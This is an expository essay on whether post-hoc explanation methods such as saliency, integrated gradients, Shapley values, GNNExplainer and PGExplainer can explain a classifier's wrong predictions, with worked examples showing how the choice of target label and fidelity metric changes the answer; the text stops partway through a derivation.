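# Can post-hoc explanation methods explain a model's wrong predictions, and does the choice of method bias the answer?

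## What would it mean to explain a wrong prediction?

Post-hoc explanation methods are tools for working out why a trained machine-learning model produced a particular output. For a model that sorts photographs, such a tool might produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. For a model that decides loan applications, it might rank the applicant's details by their influence on the decision. Developers often use these tools to find faults. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used them. Debugging was a goal for 52.9%, and 23.5% either did not check whether their explanations matched the model or assumed that they did.

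VGG-16, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, labelled a photograph "sandbar" when the correct label was "volcano". In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) drew a heat map of the photograph for each label. The map for "sandbar" highlighted the foreground, and the map for "volcano" highlighted the volcano. The foreground helps to explain why the model output "sandbar". What in the photograph makes "volcano" the correct label is a different question, and the answer is the mountain.

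### Classifiers, explainers and graphs

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network usually does this by computing a score for every class and choosing the class with the highest score. That class is the predicted label, ŷ, and the correct class is the true label, y. A prediction is wrong when ŷ ≠ y, which means some other class outscored the correct one. The correct class may still have scored well. For example, "volcano" was among VGG-16's top five classes for the photograph it labelled "sandbar".

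A post-hoc explainer works on a trained model without changing it. Model-aware explainers use the model's internals, such as its hidden activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) or its gradients, which measure how much an output would change after a tiny change in each part of the input. The method behind the volcano maps is model-aware. Model-agnostic explainers work without using the model's internals. They alter the input, for instance by covering a patch of the image, and record what happens to the output.

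*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compares explainers for graph neural networks on correct and wrong predictions separately. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. One of the graphs in the study comes from eBay and has about 289,000 nodes, of which 208,000 are transactions that the network must label legitimate or fraudulent. Each layer of the network combines a node's features with information from its neighbours, a process called message passing, so after two layers a transaction's label can depend on nodes two steps away. An explanation is a mask that gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each edge and sometimes to the node features too. Keeping only the edges with the highest weights leaves a small subgraph. If the network labels a legitimate transaction fraudulent, the subgraph should contain the connections that led to that label.

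### The model and the phenomenon

Amara and colleagues separate two aims that a user may have. A model-focused explanation shows why the model predicted the label ŷ. A phenomenon-focused explanation shows what in the data supports the true label y, whatever the model predicted. When the prediction is correct, the two labels are the same, and a single explanation can serve both aims. The eBay study covers only fraudulent transactions that the network had classified correctly, so it reports one set of results for both aims.

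When a prediction is wrong, the predicted label differs from the true one, so explaining the model and explaining the phenomenon require different evidence. For example, if a network flags an honest transaction as fraud, evidence of the buyer's honesty does not explain the flag. The connections that led to the flag do, although they are not evidence of fraud. A user may still reasonably want to explain the phenomenon. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) works with models that fill in missing facts in a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. Its method selects a small subgraph from which the model can recover the true answer, even where the model originally gave a different one. This helps someone who wants support for a fact, but it does not explain the original mistake.

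The two aims also agree less on correct predictions than they first appear to. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) point out that any claim about the world drawn from an explanation relies on two separate checks, one comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes and the other comparing the explanation with the model. They argue that even perfect results on both would not establish that the model reaches its answers through the process that produces the outcomes in nature. An explanation of an accurate model can suggest a hypothesis about the phenomenon, but confirming it takes outside evidence, such as an experiment.

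*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) presents an explainer that describes in words the features that raise a class's score. For one image, it attributed the label "goldfish" to the glass aquarium in the background. The label can be correct even if the model relied on the aquarium. The explanation would then accurately describe why the model chose the label, but not what makes an animal a goldfish.

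*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for tabular data, which method performs better depends on the aim of the explanation. The paper compared two versions of Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides credit for an output among the input features. The interventional version breaks the correlations between features and credits only those the model uses. The observational version keeps the correlations and spreads credit across related features. It even credited body mass index in a mortality model that did not have it as an input.

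Whether this is a defect depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model, and when Chen and colleagues changed applicants' features in the order given by the interventional version, the predicted risk of default fell much faster than with the observational version. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one particular model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the observational ranking recovered more of those genes than the interventional one. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still treats the choice between being true to the model and true to the data as a basic design choice, and notes that an explainer with no access to the model can only be true to the data.

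So the gap between model and phenomenon exists for correct predictions as well. Errors make it impossible to overlook.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that evaluations often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and they suggest that plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the most dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

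When a good model is right for good reasons, a faithful explanation will tend to look plausible, but there is much less reason to expect this when the model is wrong. In one of the images that Yamauchi and colleagues examined, a classifier had labelled a jay as a little blue heron. Two earlier explanation methods produced "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which sound like facts about a bird. But shifting the model's internal representation of the image slightly towards either phrase lowered the score for "little blue heron". The new method produced "wetland habitat", and shifting the representation towards that phrase raised the score. Wetland habitat is weak evidence that the bird is a heron, since jays can visit wetlands, but it makes sense as a reason for the model's output because most of the heron photographs in the training data show wetlands.

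The heron case is suggestive but not conclusive, because the explainer picks phrases by the same measure used to score them, so its phrase was bound to score well. The training photographs provide more independent support. A direct test would be to show the model the same jay against a dry background and see whether the label changed.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue from this distinction that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct labels, because those labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done. They say researchers should be able to "interpret incorrect model predictions, just the same as correct ones". With the volcano photograph, an evaluator who scored heat maps by their overlap with the volcano would give a low score to the map of the foreground, even though that map is the one that is relevant to the mistake.

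Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, count an accurate prediction among the conditions for a successful explanation, and they class explanations of confident but incorrect predictions as potentially misleading. They worry that users will accept such an explanation without noticing that anything is wrong. This is a real danger for users who don't know the true label, because a fluent reason for ŷ can look like support for ŷ. But a developer who knows the true label can already see that the prediction is wrong, and for that developer errors are often the cases most worth explaining.

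A faithful explanation may also be unavailable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes this difficulty to ordinary training, which rewards a model only for its predictions and does not tie them to variables that people could later read as reasons. The usual alternative is to design a model to be interpretable from the start, but Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests of faithfulness.

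### Where errors come from

The cause of a mistake limits how informative its explanation can be, and causes differ. In the example of the jay and the heron, a misleading cue accompanied a class in training and then appeared without it. In other cases, the evidence in the input is missing or ambiguous, as when two breeds of dog look almost alike. Sometimes a wrong label in the training data has led the model to a false association. Sometimes the input is unlike anything the model was trained on.

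Anyone explaining a model's wrong predictions first has to establish that they are wrong. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five expert reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision model made on a relabelled part of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. In 298 cases (about 44%), the model was right, the correct answer was unclear, or the label was faulty. The reviewers confirmed one disputed "taxi", for example, by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up what its taxis look like.

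Of the 378 mistakes that remained after the review, 64.0% were confusions between similar classes. Another 14.3% involved an object that resembled a known class but had no class of its own, such as a chinchilla that the model labelled "hamster". The panel attributed 13.8% to spurious cues. In one case, the model labelled a scene with a desk, a mouse and a monitor "desktop computer", although no such computer was visible. The remaining 7.9% were unusual examples of their class. These categories are based on how the images look to people, so they are informed guesses about why the model was wrong. For example, the model could have confused two similar dogs because of the carpet in the image.

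*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by the stage at which they arise. The training data can contain misleading cues or wrong labels. The model itself can be defective, for instance when a programming error resets some of its trained weights to their starting values. Once in use, the model can also receive unfamiliar inputs.

This ordering shows a limit of the most common explanations, which rank the parts of a single input. A heat map can mark a misleading background, but not a missing detail or a bad label on another picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a sheep that a model labelled as a dog and traces the error to training images, one of a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and one that contained both a dog and a sheep. A heat map of the test photograph might have shown which part of the sheep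 counted towards "dog", but not where the association came from.

### What a meaningful explanation has to do

An explanation of a wrong prediction has to depend on the model that made it, because another model might have classified the same input correctly. An explainer that would return the same result for both models has not explained the error. Adebayo and colleagues found that one group of methods, which modify the backward pass used to compute gradients, are insensitive to the parameters in a network's higher layers, so they will miss a fault in those layers. Amara and colleagues include baselines that do not use the model, such as one that ranks edges by their distance from the node being explained. Such a ranking might happen to pick out the right part of the graph, but it would be the same whether the prediction was right or wrong.

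The explanation also has to identify what drove the error. Listing the evidence for ŷ is not enough, because the wrong class had to outscore the right one. The foreground of the volcano photograph counted towards "sandbar", but the map does not show why it outweighed the model's evidence for "volcano". *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) addresses this contrast by separating the image regions that sustain the wrong class from those that support the correct class once the prediction has changed.

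Finally, the explanation has to let someone predict the model's behaviour or correct it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test called forward simulation, in which people try to predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, without seeing the model. If wetlands explain the heron prediction, a user should expect the model to give other birds in wetlands the same label, and a developer can try the obvious remedy of adding photographs of herons in other places. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise hold that faithfulness is necessary in most cases but insufficient, since an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to give meaningful insight.

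But practical benefit does not replace the other two requirements. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it could better judge when to trust the model, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

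## How do the methods work, and which label do they explain?

An explainer that ranks the parts of an input does so for a particular number, and a classifier produces one score per class, so the user has to choose which number to explain. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use these methods. The first item includes stating that number, such as a class's raw score or the probability computed from it. The predicted class is the obvious choice when the prediction is correct, but when it is wrong, a user could reasonably choose the score of the predicted label, the score of the true label or the difference between them.

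### One mistake and three targets

Suppose a model sorts photographs of wolves and huskies using three features. This is a simplified version of an example that the developers of LIME, an explainer described below, used in an experiment with people.

wolf score = 3·snow + 1·muzzle + 2·fur

husky score = 0·snow + 2.5·muzzle + 2·fur

A photograph shows a husky standing in snow, and all three features equal 1. The wolf score is 6 and the husky score is 4.5, so the model outputs "wolf". If 0 stands for an absent feature, each feature contributes its weight times its value:

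| Feature | Wolf (predicted) | Husky (true) | Wolf minus husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Muzzle | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

All three columns describe the model accurately, but they differ in how much they reveal about the mistake. The wolf column ranks fur second, although fur adds the same amount to both scores and so doesn't affect which is higher. The husky column gives snow no credit. The last column shows that snow favoured the wrong label, the muzzle favoured the right one, and fur made no difference.

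Removing features one at a time confirms this. Without snow, the scores are 3 for wolf and 4.5 for husky, so the model correctly predicts husky. Without fur, the scores are 4 and 2.5, so the error remains. Without the muzzle, wolf's lead widens, with scores of 5 and 2.

The husky column still describes the model. It lists what this model uses as evidence for "husky", which might have little to do with real huskies if the model had also learned a bad cue for them. Applying an explainer to the true label therefore does not guarantee a sound explanation of the phenomenon.

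The choice between scores and probabilities also matters. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Here the probability of "wolf" is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. Its gradient is about 0.45 for snow, −0.22 for the muzzle and 0 for fur, the last column of the table scaled down. A user who asks about the probability of "wolf" therefore gets a contrast with "husky" without asking for one. With more than two classes, the contrast is with all the other classes, weighted by their probabilities.

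### Gradients of a class score

In a linear model like this one, the weights show directly how much each feature matters to a class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extend that idea to deep networks. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀, its score for a class c behaves roughly as if it were:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

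Saliency runs the image through the network, takes the score of class c, and works backwards through the layers to find the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel. For a colour image, it keeps the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel. This takes one backward pass.

The choice of c sets the target label. Simonyan and colleagues displayed maps for the highest-scoring class, but for an object-localization contest they made a map for each of the top five classes, so four of every five maps concerned a label that the network had not output. Taking absolute values hides whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. A saliency map of the wolf score minus the husky score would show snow at 3 and the muzzle at 1.5, without showing that the muzzle had counted against the error.

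Simonyan and colleagues also used gradients to generate an image typical of each class. They preferred raw scores to probabilities for this, since a class's probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall. An explanation of why the model chose "wolf" over "husky", however, has to take the scores of other classes into account.

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input, which can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so saliency gives x no credit, although x is the only input. Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients on a straight line from there to the actual input x:

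IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the integral.

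F can be the score of any class or the difference between two scores. The method is linear in F, so subtracting the husky attributions from the wolf attributions gives exactly the attributions for the wolf score minus the husky score.

The baseline needs as much care as the label. If the baseline photograph already contains snow, x_i − x′_i is 0 for that feature, and the snow that caused the wolf error gets no credit. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) divides the credit equally, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to x₂. Both attributions are correct, but each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

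Grad-CAM, the method behind the volcano and sandbar maps, works on a hidden layer instead of the pixels. An image network's hidden layers contain channels, grids of numbers that record where in the image some learned pattern appears. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes three steps. The first is to compute the gradient of the target class's score with respect to each channel A_k, usually in the last convolutional layer. The second is to average each channel's gradients over all positions, which gives one weight α_k per channel. The third is to combine the channels and keep only the positive values:

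heat map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

The map is coarse because the hidden layer has a lower resolution than the image. The last step removes negative values, so a map for "wolf" cannot show which regions counted against "wolf". A second map, for "husky", may recover some of that information.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues survey the graph versions of these methods in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020). In these versions, saliency uses squared gradients as importance scores. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the final node embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each node after the network's last layer. They conclude that this version of Grad-CAM cannot explain models that classify individual nodes, yet Amara and colleagues include Grad-CAM in a comparison devoted to node classification.

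Some explainers score nodes, but the comparison requires a score for every edge. Amara and colleagues therefore give each edge the average importance of the two nodes it joins. An edge between two important nodes can then rank highly even if the message passed along it had little effect on the prediction.

### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion requires only the model's outputs. For a graph G and a target class c, the importance of an edge e is the change in the output when that edge is missing:

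importance of e = f_c(G) − f_c(G without e)

The label determines which output f_c the method explains, as it does for gradients. The method runs the model separately for every edge, and in Amara and colleagues' tests it was about 10,000 times slower than saliency.

Occlusion handles combinations of features badly because it removes one at a time. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a credit of 1 and the credits total 2, although the output is only 1. Occlusion gives too little credit when either of two cues would be enough. If a model outputs "wolf" whenever it detects snow or pine forest, and it mislabels a photograph that contains both, removing one cue changes nothing, so occlusion gives no credit to either cause of the error.

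Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination of features. Let v(S) be the target class's score when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This is the average amount that feature i adds when the features arrive in random order. Both features get 1/2 in the x₁x₂ example, and so do snow and forest when either is sufficient for an output of 1. The drawback is cost. The number of sets doubles with every additional feature, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

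LIME and SHAP approximate a complicated model near one input with a simple additive one:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ_i φ_i z_i, where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent

LIME creates many altered copies of the input, records the model's score for the target class on each, and fits g so that it matches those scores. Copies closer to the original get a larger weight π(z), so the fit minimises

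Σ_z π(z) × (f_c(z) − g(z))²

together with a penalty that keeps g simple. The fitted coefficients are the explanation. SHAP is a family of methods based on Shapley values. One of them, KernelSHAP, runs the same kind of regression with weights that depend on how many features are present:

π(z) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|))

C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| features from d. With these weights and all possible combinations included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the combinations.

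LIME and KernelSHAP need no access to the model's internals. TreeSHAP, another SHAP method, uses the branches of decision trees to calculate Shapley values exactly and quickly. Shapley values can therefore come from a black-box method or from one that depends on the model's structure.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, apply Shapley values to whole subgraphs. Their method, SubgraphX, starts with the full graph and repeatedly prunes nodes until only a small connected subgraph remains. It cannot try every sequence of removals, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on promising sequences but still tries neglected ones. At each step, it chooses the removal a with the highest value of

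Q(a) + λ R(a) √(ΣC) / (1 + C(a))

Q(a) is the average reward from earlier searches that made this removal, and R(a) is the score of the subgraph it leaves. C(a) is the number of times the search has already chosen this removal, ΣC is the sum of those counts over all the available removals, and λ sets how much the search explores.

Yuan and colleagues' SubgraphX scores a subgraph by its Shapley value for the predicted class, treating the subgraph as one player and each nearby node as another. It considers only nodes close enough to affect the prediction, which are at most as many steps away as the model has layers, and it samples combinations of them. It needs the model's outputs and the number of layers, but no gradients. A user could run the same search on the true class's score instead.

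### What replaces a missing feature

To calculate v(S), an explainer has to put something in place of the features outside S. The two versions of Shapley values that Chen and colleagues compared differ at exactly this point:

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x) | do(S)]

observational: v(S) = E[f(x) | S]

E stands for an average. The interventional version fixes the features in S and draws the others without regard to the fixed values. The observational version, which Sarpong and Commey call conditional, draws the others from values that are likely given the features in S. The two versions give the same result only when the features are independent.

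Suppose the wolf and husky data also record pine trees, which the model does not use. Snow and trees are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Both equal 1 in the photograph. For the wolf score, the interventional value is 3 for snow and 0 for trees, since changing the trees never changes the output.

The conditional values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If trees are added first, the expected value of snow rises from 0 to 0.8, which raises the expected wolf score by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Snow then contributes the remaining 0.6. If snow is added first, it contributes 3, and trees contribute nothing. The averages are 1.8 for snow and 1.2 for trees.

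The conditional values correctly reflect that trees are informative about the score in this data. But removing the trees from the photograph would not change the model's answer, so a developer could not fix the error that way. Body mass index received credit in Chen and colleagues' mortality model through the same mechanism. They also consider the mechanism useful, because credit for a sensitive feature that the developers had deliberately excluded could reveal that other features were acting as proxies for it.

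The choice between conditional and interventional values is separate from the choice of label. In the example, the target was "wolf", the model's own prediction, and the conditional values still gave 40% of the credit to something the model never used. So selecting the predicted label doesn't by itself make an explanation model-focused. An analyst could also apply interventional values to the true label and learn only what raises this model's score for "husky".

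Interventional values also have a drawback. They depend on the model's output for unnatural combinations of features, such as heavy snow with tropical beach trees, and the model may behave differently on real inputs. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider the phrase "the Shapley value of feature i" incomplete unless researchers also state how they handled missing features. KernelSHAP uses the interventional version by default.

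Someone interested in the phenomenon can also get a similar benefit by changing the model. In the simulated drug-response study, Chen and colleagues replaced their model with one whose training spreads weight across correlated genes, and interventional values then recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the new model took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values had taken six hours on a laptop.

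### Masks trained to preserve a prediction

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, define an explanation as a small subgraph G_S, with node features X_S, that has high mutual information with the model's prediction Y:

MI = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S, X = X_S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the label. The model does not change while GNNExplainer runs, so H(Y) is constant. The task is then to find a subgraph on which the model is as certain as possible. There are far too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer learns a soft mask:

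1. It takes the part of the graph that can influence the node in question, and writes its edges as a matrix A.
2. It assigns each edge an adjustable number in a matrix M. The sigmoid function σ converts these to weights between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies the edges by their weights and runs the network on the result.
4. It calculates a loss and uses gradient descent to adjust M, then repeats the process. Extra terms in the loss keep the mask small and push the weights towards 0 or 1.
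5. It removes the edges with low weights. What remains is the explanation.

A similar mask can select node features.

Entropy alone does not specify a label. A model can be certain of any class, and this matters when the wrong label has a strong competitor. In the wolf example, keeping only snow makes the model 95% confident in "wolf", while keeping only the muzzle makes it 82% confident in "husky". Ying and colleagues also give a version with an explicit label y, which minimises

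−log P(Y = y | G = A ⊙ σ(M), X)

where ⊙ means multiplying the matrices entry by entry. They specify that y should be the predicted label if the question is why the model predicted a class, and the true label if the question is how to make the model predict the desired class. The distinction between the two targets has thus been part of GNNExplainer from the beginning, although it appears only in a footnote.

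GNNExplainer's loss uses probabilities, so its explanations resemble the contrast in the table. If the target is "wolf", the best mask on the three features keeps only snow. It drops the muzzle, which would raise the husky score, and the size penalty removes fur. If the target is "husky", the mask keeps only the muzzle. Saliency applied to the raw wolf score would rank fur above the muzzle. A difference between GNNExplainer and saliency on a wrong prediction may therefore come from whether each uses probabilities or raw scores, regardless of its access to the model's internals.

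GNNExplainer has to train a new mask for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, avoid this with PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network to produce masks for many predictions. To explain the label of node v, this network takes the model's embeddings of v and of the two nodes i and j at the ends of an edge, and calculates a score for the edge:

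ω_ij = MLP(z_i, z_j, z_v)

MLP is the small network, and each z is an embedding. PGExplainer then adds random noise and converts the score to a weight:

e_ij = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω_ij) / τ)

The number ε is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a small τ pushes the weights close to 0 or 1. The weights still vary smoothly with ω_ij, so gradients can pass through them during training. After training, PGExplainer can explain new nodes without being retrained.

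Its target is the model's whole set of probabilities. The loss compares the prediction on the original graph G_o with the prediction on the masked graph G_s:

−Σ_c P(Y = c | G_o) × log P(Y = c | G_s)

For the husky photograph, the masked input should reproduce the model's output of 82% for "wolf" and 18% for "husky". Keeping only the snow gives 95% for "wolf", which is too high. Keeping the snow and the muzzle matches the output exactly, because the fur has no net effect. The explanation would then include both the snow, which caused the error, and the muzzle, which is evidence against it, but the mask has no negative values to distinguish them.

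### Methods that do not use the model, and a blurred line

Besides ranking edges by distance, Amara and colleagues use two other baselines that ignore the model. One assigns random importance. The other, personalised PageRank, imagines someone walking along the graph's edges at random, who returns to the node being explained with probability α at each step. If e is a list with 1 for that node and 0 for all others, and W contains the probabilities of moving between neighbours, the share of time r spent at each node satisfies

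r = αe + (1 − α)Wr

PageRank ranks the parts of the graph that its random walker visits most often highest. A graph network uses only nearby nodes, so favouring short distances is a reasonable guess. Neither distance nor PageRank uses the model, so neither can take a target label as input.

Even so, Amara and colleagues class both as model-agnostic, along with occlusion, SubgraphX, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. GNNExplainer alters the input, as a black-box method would, but it trains its mask with gradients that pass back through the model's layers. PGExplainer fits the class even less well because it also takes the model's hidden embeddings as input.

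| Method | What it uses from the model | Where the target label enters | Class in GraphFramEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Gradients at the input | Class score | Model-aware |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients between a baseline and the input | Class score | Model-aware |
| Grad-CAM | Hidden activations and gradients | Class score | Model-aware |
| Occlusion | Outputs | Class score or probability | Model-agnostic |
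| LIME, KernelSHAP | Outputs | Class score or probability | Not compared |
| SubgraphX | Outputs and the number of layers | Output for the predicted class | Model-agnostic |
| GNNExplainer | Outputs, and gradients to train the mask | Label in the loss, or none in the entropy version | Model-agnostic |
| PGExplainer | Outputs, hidden embeddings and gradients | The model's full set of probabilities | Model-agnostic |
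| PageRank, distance | Nothing | Nowhere | Model-agnostic |

Part of the confusion arises because "model-agnostic" can describe either which models a method can explain or how much access to the model it needs. Ying and colleagues use the term in the first sense, because GNNExplainer works with any graph network that passes messages between nodes. Luo and colleagues also call GNNExplainer model-agnostic, but in the same paper they group it with "whitebox" methods.

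Sundararajan and colleagues point out that gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks with identical outputs for every input have identical integrated gradients. Someone without access to the internals could estimate these gradients by changing each input slightly and recording the output, though this would be much slower. Grad-CAM also depends on the hidden layers, so its heat maps may differ between two networks that produce the same outputs.

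A search that used only outputs could also find a mask like GNNExplainer's, but gradient descent is the usual and faster way. Whether access to internals makes an explanation more faithful is a separate question. Comparing the average scores of Amara and colleagues' two classes cannot answer it, because the model-agnostic class includes both methods that use gradients and methods that do not use the model at all.

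## How are explanations scored, and what do the scores mean when the prediction is wrong?

Researchers usually score explanations either by feeding parts of the input back to the model and recording whether its output changes, or by comparing the explanation with reasons that people have marked as correct. Both approaches were designed mainly for correct predictions. When a prediction is wrong, either can give a low score to an accurate explanation.

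### Fidelity

Amara and colleagues test an explanation by running the network on two altered graphs. One contains only the explanation, for which they usually keep the ten edges with the highest weights. The other contains everything except the explanation. Let ŷ(S) be the label the network gives to the explanation alone, and ŷ(rest) the label it gives to what remains. The model-focused scores are

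fid+ = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(rest) = ŷ]

fid− = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(S) = ŷ]

where N is the number of predictions, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Both scores are the share of cases in which the label changes. A necessary explanation has a fid+ near 1, because the label changes when the explanation is missing. A sufficient explanation has a fid− near 0, because it reproduces the label by itself.

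The phenomenon-focused scores use the true label y:

fid+ = (1/N) Σ |1[ŷ = y] − 1[ŷ(rest) = y]|

fid− = (1/N) Σ |1[ŷ = y] − 1[ŷ(S) = y]|

These count how often the prediction changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The characterization score combines necessity and sufficiency in a weighted harmonic mean:

charact = (w₊ + w₋) / (w₊/fid+ + w₋/(1 − fid−))

Amara and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. An explainer with a fid+ of 0.4 and a fid− of 0.1 has a 1 − fid− of 0.9, so its harmonic mean is 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 0.55. The ordinary average of 0.4 and 0.9 would be 0.65. The harmonic mean is lower because it stays closer to the smaller value, so excellent sufficiency cannot make up for poor necessity.

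The limit of ten edges matters too. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark for graph explainers, points out that the full input is also a faithful explanation. That explanation reproduces the prediction perfectly but doesn't narrow down which parts of the input matter.

### Scoring one mistake by hand

Suppose a network classifies scientific papers as physics, biology or chemistry from their citation links. One biology paper has three links. Link A adds 3 to the physics score, link B adds 2 to the biology score, and link C adds 1 to the chemistry score. Physics has the highest score, so the network misclassifies the paper as physics. The table gives the scores for four possible explanations.

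| Explanation | Label from explanation alone | Label from the rest | Model fid+ | Model fid− | Phenomenon fid+ | Phenomenon fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Physics | Biology | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Biology | Physics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Chemistry | Physics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | Physics | Chemistry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Link A caused the error, and it gets a perfect characterization score of 1 in both versions. In the model version, that is the right result. Link B is the only evidence for the true label, so a user who wants to explain the phenomenon should prefer it. But the phenomenon version gives link B the worst possible values, a fid+ of 0 and a fid− of 1. (The characterization formula then becomes 0/0, which is best treated as 0.)

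The reason lies in the formula. When the prediction is wrong, 1[ŷ = y] is 0, and for that input the phenomenon scores reduce to

fid+ = 1[ŷ(rest) = y]

fid− = 1[ŷ(S) = y]

Fidelity+ is therefore 1 if removing the explanation yields the true label, and fidelity− is 1 if the explanation alone yields it. A high fidelity− means that an explanation is insufficient, so a subgraph that recovers the true label is scored as insufficient. Link C leads the network to a third label that is also wrong, but it counts as sufficient because its fidelity− is 0.

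When the prediction is wrong, the score conflicts with its stated purpose. Amara and colleagues say their evaluation compares the label from the explanatory subgraph with the target label, which is the true label y when the user wants to explain the phenomenon. An explainer that receives y as its target and finds a subgraph that makes the network output y has done what the user asked. But if the network's original prediction was wrong, the explainer's fidelity− is 1 and its characterization score is 0.

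When the prediction is wrong, Fidelity+ measures whether deleting the explanation corrects the mistake. This helps explain why the model chose ŷ over y, which is a model-focused question. A low phenomenon score on errors therefore cannot show that an explainer failed to find evidence for the true label.

Sufficiency for the true label y could simply be scored as the share of explanations from which the network predicts y, whatever it originally predicted. Necessity is harder to score because the network did not predict y from the full graph, so removing the explanation cannot change a correct prediction.

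Probabilities avoid this difficulty. In an appendix, Amara and colleagues also define phenomenon scores as the fall in the probability of y:

fid+ = (1/N) Σ (f(G)_y − f(rest)_y)

fid− = (1/N) Σ (f(G)_y − f(S)_y)

If softmax converts the scores in the example to probabilities, the probability of biology is 0.24 on the full graph, 0.79 with link B alone and 0.04 without link B. Link B has a fid+ of 0.20 and a fid− of −0.54, so it is necessary and more than sufficient. Link A has a fid+ of −0.42 and a fid− of 0.20, so it now does worse than link B on both scores. The two published versions of the phenomenon scores therefore rank these two explanations in opposite orders for the same mistake. Amara and colleagues report their results with the label-based version.

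### When the two versions are the same

On a correct prediction, the model and phenomenon versions always agree. On a wrong prediction, they can disagree only if the altered graph yields a third label, one that is neither ŷ nor the true label. The model version then counts a change because the new label differs from ŷ, while the phenomenon version counts none because the prediction is still wrong.

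With two classes, there is no third label. If ŷ ≠ y, any label other than ŷ must be y, which gives

1[ŷ(rest) ≠ ŷ] = 1[ŷ(rest) = y]

1[ŷ(S) ≠ ŷ] = 1[ŷ(S) = y]

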